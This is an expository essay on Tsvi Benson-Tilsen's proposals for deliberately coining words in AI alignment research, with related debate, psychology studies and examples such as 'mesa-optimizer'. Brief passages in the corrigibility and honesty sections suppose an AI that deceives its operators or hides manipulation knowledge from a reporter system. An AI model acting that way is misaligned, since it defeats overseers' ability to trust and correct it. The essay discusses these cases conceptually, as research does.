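# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on deliberate lexicogenesis: coining words for alignment research

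## The essay and its argument that alignment research lacks words

Lexicogenesis is the making of new words, and *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* is a long essay about doing it on purpose. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, published it in May 2023 on his blog and on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share informal work. He proposes that people who think about new things need new words, and that they could get faster and better at making them if they treated word-making as a skill and practised it together.

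According to the Foresight Institute's profile of him, Benson-Tilsen joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on safe AI, in June 2017 and worked on the foundations of rational agency. His page on the funding site Manifund now reads "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement".

Aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, means getting it to do what people want. Benson-Tilsen takes his recent examples from this field because he worked in it when he wrote the essay. He uses "lexicogenesis" broadly, to also include new phrases, new grammar and notation, and new uses of old words. Its raw material is the morpheme, the smallest piece of language that carries meaning, such as "un-", "cat" or "-ness". He leaves aside words coined for fun or for art, the construction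 of whole languages, and attempts to limit an existing word to one meaning. He also warns that the essay is speculative, that he is not a linguist, and that he speaks only English.

He worked in agent foundations, the part of the field that does theoretical research on what agents, goals and beliefs are. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page describes its subject as "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents" and notes that some people think alignment depends on clearing these up, while others prefer more prosaic approaches. Researchers use the word deconfusion for making a muddled topic clear enough to reason about without contradiction. Many of them would also call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic concepts, questions and methods.

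### From forgotten ideas to missing words

Someone could test whether English has enough words by calling ideas to mind and checking each one for an adequate expression. Nearly all of them would pass, but people recall ideas that have words much more easily than ideas that lack them, so the test mostly samples ideas that already have words. Benson-Tilsen's argument starts with this problem, which he calls a survivorship bias. As evidence that ideas are lost, he points to how often people say there isn't a good word for something and then lose track of the thing itself. The bias removes one reason for thinking the vocabulary complete, but the essay still needs other grounds for thinking it incomplete.

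Benson-Tilsen's first example is a photograph of a leaf. With no botanical training, he sees "a curled dark green leaf with red veins". A botanist sees supervolute vernation and scalariform secondary venation. The first term means that the new leaf emerges with one edge curled inward and the other wrapped around it, and the second means that the side veins run parallel at even distances, like the rungs of a ladder. Such details help botanists tell species apart. But the botanist has also spent years looking at leaves, and the example doesn't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of having the words. The example supports a more modest claim, that a term like "scalariform" marks a feature as worth checking on the next plant, while someone without the term has to notice the ladder pattern again.

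He argues that everybody is in the untrained position when it comes to minds. He asks the reader to imagine a language without mental words such as "belief", "memory" and "desire". Its speakers could still predict that a woman walking in a straight line would pass them on the other side of the pavement. They could not explain why shoppers had suddenly begun to buy up toilet paper, because the explanation depends on the shoppers' belief that a shortage is coming. They also could not hand down stories about decisions and quarrels, so their knowledge of such things would never accumulate. Benson-Tilsen claims that present-day speakers are in much the same position on the deeper question of how minds, or something within minds, come to determine the course of the world.

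That step is an analogy, and he has no independent test of it. It gets some support from the fact that most of the people he knows in AGI alignment invent words for the concepts they work with. One of the better-known examples is "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. People would have less reason to invent words if they had all the ones they needed. But jargon also grows for social reasons, so its abundance is weak evidence about what a field lacks.

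The last step of the argument is that names let a train of thought continue across several sessions. In his account, a good stretch of thinking on a hard problem lasts minutes or hours and produces connections, new questions, and old ideas freed from their usual roles, more than one person can keep in mind. Someone working with a physical object can leave part of this in the object, which stays as it is overnight. Someone trying to work out what a goal is has no such object, and will lose most of these ideas by the next session unless they name them. He compares names to subroutines in programming. Early programs jumped from line to line by "goto" instructions, which made them very hard to follow. Programmers regained control by enclosing stretches of code under names, so that they could think about each stretch as a unit and use it again.

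Benson-Tilsen treats coining words as one bottleneck among many. One objection is that the hard part of science is doing experiments and building things. He calls this "clearly somewhat true" and adds that in many areas the words already exist or hardly matter. Another objection is that the hard part is wrestling with ideas. He says this might be right, and claims only that wrestling with ideas and naming them are related.

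### Why one concept drags in the others

If alignment research lacks words because it lacks the concepts behind them, coining words is a smaller part of the job than developing those concepts. Benson-Tilsen took up the larger part in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, which he finished on 4 September 2023. The essay starts from the premise that researchers' current concepts are inadequate for alignment, with "corrigibility" as a leading example.

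A corrigible AI is one that accepts correction from its makers. Benson-Tilsen quotes a well-known statement of the problem, which describes an agent that reasons as if from the programmers' side. The agent regards itself as incomplete and possibly flawed, welcomes an outside force that wants to fix it, and distrusts even its own calculation that some drastic action would be excellent. He finds this compelling, but points out that it relies heavily on "error", "mistaken" and "good thing", which people understand from their own experience of wanting things but no one can yet specify for a machine. The most prominent technical substitute is the utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world. It captures only some of the properties described in the passage. For instance, an agent that maximises a fixed score cannot take into account that the score itself might be wrong.

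The words related to "value" ("goal", "wanting", "trying", "motive") are in a similar state, and he doubts that anyone can do without them. An AI is useful largely because it chooses actions for their consequences, and something has to determine which consequences it aims at. Researchers who try to avoid the concept tend to reinvent it in a worse form. He compares them to programmers who refuse to use the language Lisp and end up writing a buggy version of half of it inside their own program.

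So the concepts need revision, but each is hard to revise alone because it depends on others. To revise a concept, a researcher consults the statements that use it. Take the statement that a corrigible agent does not optimize to deceive its operators. Anyone who uses it to sharpen "corrigible" also needs to know what "optimize" and "deceive" mean. Suppose that to optimize is to steer the world into a small set of possible states. Then "world" needs clarifying too. It has to include the agent's own thoughts, because operators who inspect those thoughts directly could be misled by them. Each question raises several more, and the analysis stalls. Revising one concept at a time may not help, because a scheme with one concept changed and the related ones left alone can work worse than the old scheme, which gives researchers good reason to return to the old one.

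His remedy is to analyse all the relevant concepts at once. He lists about a hundred, from "agency" and "belief" to "boundary" and "probability". The researcher starts with one, say "action", and collects examples, counterexamples and borderline cases, then the intuitions behind the word, the formal definitions that capture part of it, and the cases those definitions get wrong. The researcher also gathers sentences in which people want to use the word, including sentences that place conflicting requirements on it, and asks whether people could think without the concept. This work only has to make "action" clear enough to help with the next concept, and need not produce a definition. The next concept might be "decision". A decision is, roughly, the selection of an action, so the researcher can draw on the material already collected and try altering both concepts together. The researcher then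 checks each change against the earlier examples and sentences to see which have become clear and which cause new trouble. "Hermeneutic" refers to this back-and-forth, by analogy with a reader who understands a text through its context and the context through the text.

Benson-Tilsen says to name any new concept that seems worthwhile, though a word may also come before its concept and serve as a placeholder. He illustrates how a concept forms with a chess beginner who listens to a whole paragraph about pawns that protect other pawns, and then about attacks that remove the protection, and who at some point sees the whole situation as "undermining a pawn chain".

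Benson-Tilsen calls the method "conjectural" and "not sophisticated or tested", just the first obvious thing to try. In November 2025 he continued the work with three posts on the concept of value. This is a small start for a method meant to handle a hundred concepts together, and it remains unclear whether working on so many at once would limit the spread of questions or let them spread further.

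### The honesty example

Benson-Tilsen illustrates what goes wrong with an unrevised concept in an invented dialogue between an optimist and a critic. The optimist plans to align an AI by making it honest. People would ask it what results it expects from each of its plans and how confident it is, then reject every plan whose effects they disliked. The critic replies that an AI that doesn't aim at good outcomes will produce only bad plans. People would reject them all, and the AI would then be aligned in the sense that a sponge is. The optimist answers that people can ask the AI what it is trying to do and correct that. To build an honest AI, the optimist would train a separate reporter system that learns where the AI stores a given piece of information and reads it from there.

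The critic has several objections to the reporter. It has to be trained on cases where people already know the answer, such as the position of the cheese in a maze, and this gives no assurance about matters people cannot check. A reporter able to put unfamiliar ideas into human terms would also need a good deal of general intelligence, and aiming that intelligence at honest reports brings back much of the original problem. Translation is also hard in its own right. A grandmaster's reason for a move may be that it weakens a pawn chain, and nobody can convey this to a beginner without in effect teaching them what a pawn chain is. Finally, if the operators delete whatever the reporter identifies as knowledge of how to manipulate people, they encourage the same knowledge to re-form in a way the reporter doesn't recognise.

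Benson-Tilsen argues that the plan had failed before any of these complaints arose. Honesty looked promising because it seemed comprehensive. Honest people speak from the same viewpoint they plan from, so what they say reveals whatever steers them. This intuition assumes a mind unified enough to have beliefs in the full sense, one that behaves in all cases as if a proposition were true, or in all cases as if it were false. A reporter that reads facts out of another system's internals doesn't provide this kind of honesty. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a reporter is a fine idea as far as it goes, but the optimist has substituted it for the original idea, and using the word "honest" for both makes the substitution easy to miss.

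The optimist's switch is the best example in the two essays of the harm a missing word might do. If accurate read-out and the comprehensive kind of honesty had separate names, the optimist would have had to announce the switch. But the characters are fictional, and Benson-Tilsen adds that the real researchers behind such proposals seem to him "perfectly aware" that the concepts are problematic, so they apparently saw the problem with the vocabulary they had.

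### Whether agency really lacks concepts

Benson-Tilsen had already acknowledged that his case for new words would fail if words existed for whatever anyone would want to name. He calls this objection "a crux for me" and believes it is partly true but false on the whole. A reader of the hermeneutic-net essay raised a version of it, noting that many of the hundred concepts listed there belong to logic, probability, information theory and other established sciences, and need no philosophical redefinition.

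Cole Wyeth (2026) made the fuller argument in *"We are confused about agency"*, posted on LessWrong on 17 February. Wyeth is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo who, according to his LessWrong profile, works on algorithmic probability and decision theory. He criticises the culture of agent foundations as an insider. The title is a stock phrase in the field, and he thinks people use it partly to show that they belong. Taken literally, "confused" implies that researchers lack even the concepts they need to begin. Wyeth thinks this is an overstatement, and puts about 65% on its being the wrong description altogether. Decision theory, game theory, economics, statistics and learning theory have an extensive literature on agency and share powerful concepts such as probability. He thinks this knowledge is very likely enough to spell out most of the concepts required.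 Agency may just be intricate, as life is, with a few general principles, some hard limits and a great variety of mechanisms.

Benson-Tilsen answered in the comments that a large literature is poor evidence, since biology had one before Darwin and again before anyone knew about genomes and gene regulatory networks. He had also searched several fields himself and found little. Wyeth replied that biology before Darwin lacked even a partial answer to some of its central questions, such as where species come from. In Wyeth's view, Lamarck then supplied an account that was false but roughly on the right track. Wyeth suspects that the present understanding of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, though he admits that he does not know the history well enough to be sure. Benson-Tilsen responded with the earlier example of Linnaeus. A biologist who had just received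 the Linnaean classification could have said, correctly, that the field used to lack a conceptual scheme and now had one, while failing to imagine the advances still to come.

The dates support Benson-Tilsen on a narrow point. Wyeth treats Lamarck and Darwin as contemporaries and infers that the doubtful period was short, but Lamarck's main work on evolution appeared in 1809 and *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, so biologists had fifty years in which they could mistake a wrong theory for a mature one. Otherwise the analogy proves little either way. It shows that a field can be rich in results and still lack a fundamental concept, but not that agency is such a field, since the same could be said of any science.

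Another commenter argued that the field does have a paradigm, expected utility maximization, in which an agent picks the action with the best average score over possible outcomes, and that its anomalies are the clues to a better one. Wyeth responded that expected utility maximization works quite well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited computing power.

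Wyeth agrees that researchers lack the concepts needed to perform alignment, and this concession matters most for the case for new words. He had already named communication between people and AI systems, and corrigibility, as areas where confusion remains. He and Benson-Tilsen disagree about where to look for the missing concepts. Benson-Tilsen holds that they are central to what a mind is, while Wyeth thinks it a strategic mistake to aim at the nature of mind when the target is, for example, the nature of trust. A wordmaker persuaded by Wyeth would start by learning the vocabularies of half a dozen mathematical fields and would coin words only for concepts those vocabularies didn't cover.

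### What Benson-Tilsen later ranked higher

Benson-Tilsen had left alignment research by the time of this exchange. His *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, from November 2025, draws on about a decade of attempts at the problem, but near the start he says he does not especially think readers should try it. He writes that stopping research that makes AGI more capable is more important, and that alignment is so hard that human intelligence amplification is the better investment. He calls the problem "pre-paradigm", meaning that no one is remotely close to knowing how to look for a solution. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years at MIRI he concluded he was not smart enough to solve it, and that he thinks the same of everyone else today.

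For readers who go ahead anyway, the advice follows the 2023 essays. They will have to question what goodness, truth and concepts are, and keep gaining new concepts for as long as the research lasts. The advice includes nothing specific about coining words. Better words might speed up conceptual work, but Benson-Tilsen now expects that work to be very slow. In the comments, he compares the task to reaching the Moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most agent foundations research is like mathematicians "screwing around", which is healthy and eventually leads to calculus but takes a really long time. He thinks solving alignment within fifty years would require a different kind of work, which as far as he knows nobody has found.

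## Deciding whether an idea needs a new word

However many words alignment research lacks, anyone who wants to coin one first has to decide whether the particular idea needs it. The steps of Benson-Tilsen's test for this are scattered across his essay but fall into a rough order. Most of them are chances to discover that existing language is enough.

The first step is noticing signs that an idea may need a word. A writer might put square brackets around a long phrase so that readers take it as one unit, or join several words with hyphens. Someone might say "I don't have a good word for this, but...". A person might also keep returning to what feels like the same thought in different phrasings, perhaps with one part changing each time. In the hermeneutic-net essay, Benson-Tilsen himself uses a long bracketed phrase to describe the effects an AI should have, in terms of what people would like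 if they knew all the facts and nobody had tampered with their judgement.

The next step is to write a sentence that seems to need the word, with a placeholder where the word would go, and to ask what makes the sentence useful. Benson-Tilsen's "gold standard" of need is a sentence that someone wants to say and that is clumsy without the new word. Writing more sentences narrows down the meaning. Examples, counterexamples and borderline cases narrow it further, and may show that the idea is better divided in another way.

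"Bumfle", which he credits to Elizabeth Garrett or her friends, does well on these steps. You bumfle something when you pay for it because it is worth the full price to you alone, then tell others they can contribute if it is worth something to them. His example is a fan for a shared room. With a placeholder, the sentence would be "I'll [pay for this myself, and you can chip in if you like] the fan", which is awkward to repeat. In another sentence, someone might ask whether a flatmate bumfled the coffee machine or bought it jointly. A buyer who demands equal shares hasn't bumfled, and neither has one who wants nothing back. The existing words "treat", "split" and "chip in" each cover only part of the meaning.

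The wordmaker then looks for an existing word. They can look up synonyms of the nearest word, or ask who else must have dealt with the same thing and what they called it. Sometimes the idea is only an instance of something that already has a name, plus details that don't deserve one. Benson-Tilsen once wanted a word for the set of possible worlds. A day later he remembered that people freely attach "-space" to other words, so he could say "worldspace", which others had already used.

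He was less strict when naming the subject of his own essay. He rejects "neology", the standard term for creating new words, because he doesn't like it, "perhaps only aesthetically". That reason wouldn't pass his test, but on reflection he adds one that would, which is that "neology" emphasises how new a word is to a community, while he is interested in the act of making it.

The last step is to reduce the idea to a few short words, since the resulting phrase may already be a good enough term. For example, the bracketed phrase about what people would like when fully informed can be shortened to "aligned with human wanting", which Benson-Tilsen uses elsewhere in the same essay. The shorter phrase is less exact but adequate.

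He also rules out coinages that don't start from an idea that needs a word. He has no interest in adding words just to have more of them, or in what he calls "idea babble", which is permuting ideas without purpose and then naming the results. He excludes advertising words (such as "satisfectellent", from a Snickers campaign), clever-sounding words that don't yet have a meaning, and words that are fancy just to be fancy.

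### A word for departing in the same direction

One of the words Benson-Tilsen asks his readers for would describe two views that depart from a third in a similar direction. For example, Alice says Z, and Bob corrects her with X. Carol disagrees with Bob and prefers Y, but she can see that she and Bob have both moved away from Alice's view in somewhat the same way. Benson-Tilsen treats the three views as points, with one arrow from Z to X and another from Z to Y. The word applies if the angle between the arrows is acute, meaning that their dot product is positive.

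Suppose the three are arguing about a town library, and the coordinates record how much more money and how many more opening hours each wants than Alice does. Alice is at Z = (0, 0), Bob at X = (2, 1) and Carol at Y = (1, 3). The dot product is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. The arrows have lengths √5 and √10, so the cosine of the angle is 5/√50, or about 0.71. The angle is therefore 45 degrees, and the word applies. If Carol instead wants less money and slightly longer hours than Alice, at Y = (−2, 1), the dot product is 2×(−2) + 1×1 = −3 and the angle is about 127 degrees, so the word does not apply.

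Yet in the second case Bob and Carol both want longer hours. Benson-Tilsen's first suggestion was to say that X and Y "have shared component (from Z)", and many people would say that of these two, even though the dot product is negative. So "shared component" is too weak for what he wants to say. The definition itself also has a gap, because the result depends on how much weight each issue gets, and people who disagree about a policy often disagree about the weights too. If the library's users give opening hours three times as much weight, Bob moves to (2, 3) and Carol to (−2, 3), so the product becomes 5 and the word applies.

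His shorter suggestion is "codiverge". It avoids the first problem, but things that diverge normally move apart, and biologists already speak of codivergence when a parasite and its host split into new species in step. More importantly, Carol can say "we've both moved away from Alice in a similar direction" and everyone will understand her, which is enough for one conversation. "Codiverge" would start to be worth coining if someone had to say this often and build on it, for example in a study of whether people who codiverge from a common view later come to agree. Benson-Tilsen offers only the schematic exchange between Alice, Bob and Carol. He also admits that some of his requests set a bad example, because they don't give real contexts in which anyone wants the term.

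In a plainer failure, he once tried to name every power of ten with exponents from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.1, 1,001 names in all. He combined nine syllable beginnings with nine endings, and added four vowel syllables for the multiples of ten. Five billion, or roughly 10 to the power 9.7, became "sproyp", and two thousand became "plohg". "Somehow, mysteriously", he never found himself thinking with them. The ideas were clear, since each name stood for an exact number. But he had generated the names from a grid without having sentences to use them in, and "five billion" already worked.

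### Whether the word may come before the idea

The opposite problem is a word that someone wants to use before the idea behind it is clear, and the two essays differ on this. The lexicogenesis essay recommends against "being satisfied with making words for muddled ideas" and advises looking at many concrete examples first and coining a word only out of necessity. Benson-Tilsen compares this to programming, where a sensible person first writes a crude version that works and creates a reusable piece only after noticing the same code again and again. The hermeneutic-net essay, finished four months later, allows that the word "could come first, as a handle". The word then means something like "the idea that will turn out to fill this role, once I have learned to think better here". In places the earlier essay also favors coining the word early, for instance where it compares a new word to a seed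 crystal around which material collects.

Whether to coin a word now or wait depends on what the thinker doesn't yet know. Coining the word first is safe if the thinker knows what role the idea must play but not what plays it. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909 for whatever in the germ cells determines an inherited trait, decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. It is better to wait if the word would have to mean different things in different sentences, or if nobody can give an example. One word may then cover several ideas and hide the differences between them, as "honest" did in the dialogue between the optimist and the critic. Benson-Tilsen counts "actualizing", his contrast to "possibilizing", among his own flubs, partly because the idea behind it isn't very clear.

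A placeholder can also outlive its usefulness. Mateusz Bagiński pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that analysing a concept may bias the thinker towards keeping it, because neighbouring concepts adapt to it. In the hermeneutic-net essay, Benson-Tilsen therefore asks of every concept whether people could eliminate it and, if not, why not. Someone who coins a word early has particular reason to repeat that question.

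### Objections to coining at all

Benson-Tilsen also considers a stronger form of the objection that ideas are the hard part. In this version, human thinking is already fully general and adapted to a shortage of good new words, so other people could do about as well without an expert wordmaker's coinages. He suspects instead that people avoid mental effort and put off forming new concepts for as long as the old ones will do, so they form too few, and easier word-making would help. This is plausible, but people who avoid effort will also settle for the first convenient word, and he gives no reason to think that one tendency outweighs the other.

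Other critics think that nonce words, made up for one occasion, are enough. In their view, a researcher can say "good manifold" or "strong agency", keep thinking, and find something better along the way if it matters. Benson-Tilsen grants that this might be right, but it matches only some of his experience. Often he has had to go without a good word or work hard to get one, and shoddy nonce words confuse listeners and are hard to remember. I think the disagreement is smaller than either side does, because the placeholder in his own test is a nonce word, so they differ mainly about how soon to replace it. He would like to know how scientists talk when they have seen something and don't yet know what it is. Records of such talk would be much better evidence on this question than anyone's recollections.

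The main objection Benson-Tilsen considers is that the words already exist. He partly accepts this, and takes it as a reason to find better ways of looking up words people have already coined. He thinks the related advice to rephrase using existing words is reasonable in many contexts, but not in a science of novel things. The need test accounts for much of the objection because it requires a search for existing words before coining a new one. Figures on how often such searches succeed would settle the matter, but he gives none.

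Words may also distort the thoughts they are supposed to preserve. Benson-Tilsen has noticed that when he puts an incomplete thought into words, it often loses its subtleties and comes out clumsy and trite. He blames the words he already has. He argues that a new word has no history, so it gives its user less of an impression that it covers everything worth knowing. He concedes that people may each keep a private word for the same thing, and he doesn't know what to do about it.

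### Experiments on describing and naming

Psychologists call this distortion verbal overshadowing, where putting an experience into words can make memory or thought about it worse. In the first study in Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), people watched a film of a simulated bank robbery and then did an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick him out of a photo lineup. Those who had described him were right 25 percentage points less often. In another study in the paper, those who described the robber did so straight after the film. The difference was 22 points, but the sample was so small that the true figure could have been anywhere from less than one point to 44.

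Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the work on a much larger scale in *Registered Replication Report*. Their first protocol mistakenly had people describe the robber for five minutes right after the film, then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the lineup. Across 31 laboratories, describing him lowered accuracy by only 4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). A participating laboratory noticed the error, and the organisers decided to run a second round in the intended order before anyone had analysed the first. In the second round, accuracy dropped by 16 points (12.1 to 20.5) across 22 laboratories, with a drop in every one.

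The effect is real, and it depends heavily on timing. The change of order altered both the wait before the description and the wait before the lineup, so the comparison can't show which wait matters. When describers failed to pick the robber, they were also more likely than the others to say that he wasn't there, and less likely to pick the wrong man, so part of the difference may be caution rather than damaged memory.

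These studies don't test Benson-Tilsen's reply that new words distort less than old ones, because the participants described a face at length in ordinary words, whereas a coinage is a single label. The studies bear more directly on the need test, in which a wordmaker produces sentence after sentence about an idea using existing words. The wordmaker would do well to return to the original examples afterwards. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, gives some reason to expect this to help. It cites another of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to recognise a picture reduced the harm, as support for the view that the visual memory survives alongside the verbal one. But someone with a half-formed thought about agency has nothing like a photograph to check it against. According to *Why do words hurt*, researchers have also found the effect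 for colours, music, voices and abstract figures, but these are all things that people see or hear.

Coining a word is more like naming something than describing it. According to *When do words hurt*, naming something while first taking it in can also produce overshadowing, though the demands of the final memory task can weaken or even reverse the effect.

In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) tested whether names help people learn categories. Kaicher (2025) describes the design in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*. Participants imagined they were exploring another planet and had to learn which aliens to approach and which to avoid. There were 16 aliens of two kinds, one with flatter bases and a subtle ridge on the head, the other with rounder bases and smoother heads. After each of 144 choices, a bell or a buzz signaled whether the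 choice was right. Some participants then also saw or heard the name "leebish" or "grecious", some saw the alien move up or down to show where it lived, and some got nothing more. The names were redundant, because the bell or buzz had already revealed the category. In the second experiment, with 75 people, those who got names still learned faster than the rest.

If this held up, it would support the modest reading of the botanist example, that a term marks a difference as worth checking next time. Kaicher repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults aged 22 to 78 and found no sign that names sped up learning. People who heard the names scored about 8.5 percentage points higher than people who read them, and reliably higher than people who saw where the alien lived. But neither group with names differed reliably from people who got only the bell or buzz. Kaicher suggests that the online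 setting may have contributed to the result, since scores were lower overall than in the original. The analysis also treats each person's nine block scores as if they came from nine different people, which makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect.

*Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) appears to report the same project, and FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, records it as a failed replication. The atlas lists no other attempt, but there is at least one, described in the conference abstract *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation*. Participants steered a diver towards or away from two types of fish, and the abstract presents the work as further evidence that even redundant language influences thinking. It is therefore unsettled whether names help in such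 tasks.

Even a firm result would only partly apply to research terms, because the experimenters had fixed the two categories before they gave out the names. A researcher naming an unclear idea also has to decide where its boundary lies. If they get it wrong, the name could make the mistaken category easier to learn.

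## Making candidates and choosing among them

Benson-Tilsen knows of no systematic way to find a word for an idea that passes the need test. He first suggests making one up by whatever means work and seeing whether the result is pleasing. For anyone who gets stuck, he offers exercises that form a rough procedure when done in order.

The wordmaker takes the short phrase produced by the need test and tries to replace its words with shorter morphemes, from any language whose morphemes English speakers will recognise. For instance, "together" has three syllables and eight letters, while Latin "con-" and Greek "syn-" each have one syllable and three letters. Benson-Tilsen works through a made-up case in which English has no word "attract" for when one thing brings another closer by pulling on it. "Pull toward" is a fair summary, but it is a little long, and its two words get separated in use,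 as in "the magnet pulls the nail toward it". Latin has "ad-" for "toward", and English speakers know "tract" as "pull" from "contract", literally "pull together". Combining them gives "adtract", which is easier to say as "attract".

He knew the answer before he started, so the example shows only that these steps can produce a good word. Morphemes also only loosely determine a word's meaning. "Contract" has equally clear parts, yet it can mean to shrink, to catch a disease or to make a legal agreement.

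### Ways of forming a word

If short morphemes don't help, the wordmaker can go through the ways people have formed words in the past. Benson-Tilsen lists 26, which fall into about five families. People join existing pieces, as in "waterfall". They cut pieces out of longer words, as in "burgle" from "burglar". They take words from other languages, either whole or in translation, as with "loanword", which was translated piece by piece from the German "Lehnwort". They give an existing word a new use, as with the computer mouse. They also invent new sounds, as with "googol". A few of the 26 are of little use to a wordmaker, such as the merger of "to day" into "today", which took generations of speakers.

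His most instructive example, "lactase", comes from cutting up an existing word. Suppose a chemist wants to name the enzyme that breaks up lactose, the sugar in milk, and knows that an enzyme called diastase breaks up starch. The chemist treats "-ase" as a piece meaning "something that breaks things up" and attaches it to "lact-" to make "lactase". This cut is etymologically wrong, because "diastase" comes from the Greek for "separation", made of "dia-" and "stasis", and "-ase" is just the end of the second part. Benson-Tilsen explicitly allows such fictitious cuts, and this one caught on so widely that biochemists now use "-ase" for enzymes in general, including polymerases, which build chains instead of breaking them.

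Metaphor is the other main source of candidates. The wordmaker looks for something that resembles the idea, causes it, contains it or is an example of it, and tries words associated with that thing. The wordmaker can also borrow a metaphor from another language. French speakers, for example, followed English in naming the computer mouse after the animal, "souris".

### Choosing by feel and by criteria

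Benson-Tilsen recommends coming up with at least five candidates, which can be bad or silly. The bad ones are useful because the wordmaker can ask what each misses about the idea. If the candidates all resemble one another, noticing this makes it easier to try something different. Leaving the problem alone for a while may also help, since a useful metaphor can turn up in the meantime.

He then suggests a check borrowed from Focusing, a technique of attending to a vague inner sense until the right words for it come. The wordmaker holds the idea in mind, says the candidate, and notices whether the two fit or clash. A clash may suggest what a better word would need. This tests the word only on the person who already has the idea, and he offers no evidence that the feeling predicts whether anyone else will understand it, so his advice to ask a friend is a useful complement.

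He then gives 18 explicit criteria, and warns that they overlap, conflict and are too demanding. To fit the idea, a word should let people say something they want to say, refer to one real thing rather than a jumble, and hint at its meaning to people who know the subject. To fit the language, it should sound like the words around it, take endings easily, be easy to build new words from, and use existing morphemes where they will do, unlike "rovenzine" for a waterfall. To be easy to use, it should be short, pleasant, memorable and hard to confuse with other words. ("Nice function" is too generic to remember.) To last, it should stay useful as people learn more about the thing, and be hard to repurpose.

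The clearest conflict in his list is between two adjacent entries, "Short" and "Long". A short word is easier to say, hear and think with. But short forms are scarce. The beginnings and endings in his grid of names for powers of ten make only 81 one-syllable forms, compared with 81 × 81 = 6,561 two-syllable forms. A short word also suggests that its idea is more general and better established than it may be. One solution is to coin a long word and let people shorten it if they use it often, as they shortened "facsimile" to "fax".

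A less obvious conflict is that a self-explanatory word implies something about the thing it names that may turn out to be false. "Vitamin" combines "vita", life, with "amine", a type of chemical group, but most vitamins have no amine group. "Hippocampus" has stayed accurate because it refers only to the seahorse-like shape of a part of the brain, but a newcomer couldn't guess from it that this part is heavily involved in memory. For a field that doesn't yet understand what it is naming, a word that describes a superficial feature or a role is safer.

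Benson-Tilsen considers the objection that deliberate coinages miss the constraints of a living language. He calls this partly true and thinks a word needs feedback from actual speech to have a good chance. But he counters with the example of William Whewell, the nineteenth-century scholar who deliberately coined "scientist", "ion", "anode" and "cathode". Whewell's successes prove that deliberate coinage can work, but they don't show how often it fails.

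### Three names from alignment

Benson-Tilsen published alternatives to the name "hermeneutic net" alongside his choice. "Hermeneutic cycle" suggests a process that continues, while "spiral" or "helix" suggests one that also climbs. He also lists "mesh", "scaffold", "network" and "web", and "abductive" or "analytic" in place of "hermeneutic". "Hermeneutic load-distribution" compares the method to a building in which no single beam carries all the weight. He explains the name he chose but doesn't argue against the others. By his criteria, "cycle" and "spiral" don't suggest that the method takes many concepts together. "Load-distribution" suggests this best but is clumsy and hard to build on.

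"Net" is short, and it suggests both a structure spread over many concepts and something that might catch confusions. It also alludes to Indra's net, an infinite net with a jewel at every crossing that reflects all the others, which is his image for questions that spread without end. He uses the metaphor again in *Ah Motiva 2*, a November 2025 essay on values, where he argues against fixing a precise definition of "value" at the start because a sharply bounded notion is like a small patch of a net rather than the net itself. The name could mislead people in machine learning, who may think of a neural net, and "hermeneutic" means little to anyone who hasn't met it in philosophy or theology.

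His "-systemic" words are a family built on one stem. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), he sorts the new things a mind acquires by how they relate to what is already there, using computer programs as examples. Endosystemic novelty fits in beside the existing elements, like a new function added to a program. Diasystemic novelty runs through many elements, as when a programmer rewrites the whole program in a different style. Parasystemic novelty is tightly connected within itself but loosely connected to the rest, like a library of ready-made code. Ectosystemic novelty stays outside, like a separate program that exchanges data with the first.

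The 2025 essay shows how the shared stem of such a family makes it easy to add a term where the existing ones fail. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a value is one more element of a mind or something spread throughout it. A friendship is spread throughout, or "diasystemic", because it consists of habits of attention, memories and skills that sustain one another. For example, someone who notices a neglected friend in the street starts to care again. Wanting to be governed by a parliament fits neither description. It has to cover issues and ways of thinking that nobody has met yet, so it can't simply be added to the existing elements. Nor is it made out of the many things it regulates, any more than a table is made out of the objects resting on it. He calls this kind of value "transsystemic", meaning that it points from inside the system to beyond it.

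A stranger, however, can guess very little from these words. Benson-Tilsen offers "cross-cutting" as a synonym for "diasystemic", and it is clearer at first sight. Linguists also already use "diasystem" for a system that covers several related dialects. The regular form of the words makes the scheme look more settled than it is. In a comment on the 2023 essay, a careful reader with the definitions at hand classed a pidgin (the makeshift speech of groups without a common language) as parasystemic, whereas the essay uses pidgins to illustrate the ectosystemic case. The reader asked whether the two accounts were really the same, and Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't sure. In *the voyage of novelty* he also concedes an "unrefinedness" in the distinction between endosystemic and diasystemic, since a concept can be either, depending on how a mind integrates it.

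"Mesa-optimizer" did much better with strangers, although its derivation is wrong. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) to replace "optimization daemon". They thought the older term was misleading because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the optimizer sound like a person. They wanted a counterpart to "meta-optimizer", a system whose task is to produce or tune another optimizer. A meta-optimizer sits one layer above the base optimizer, which is training, and a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself carries out a search, sits one layer below. They wrote that "meta" is Greek for above and "mesa" is Greek for below, and noted that someone had already proposed "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

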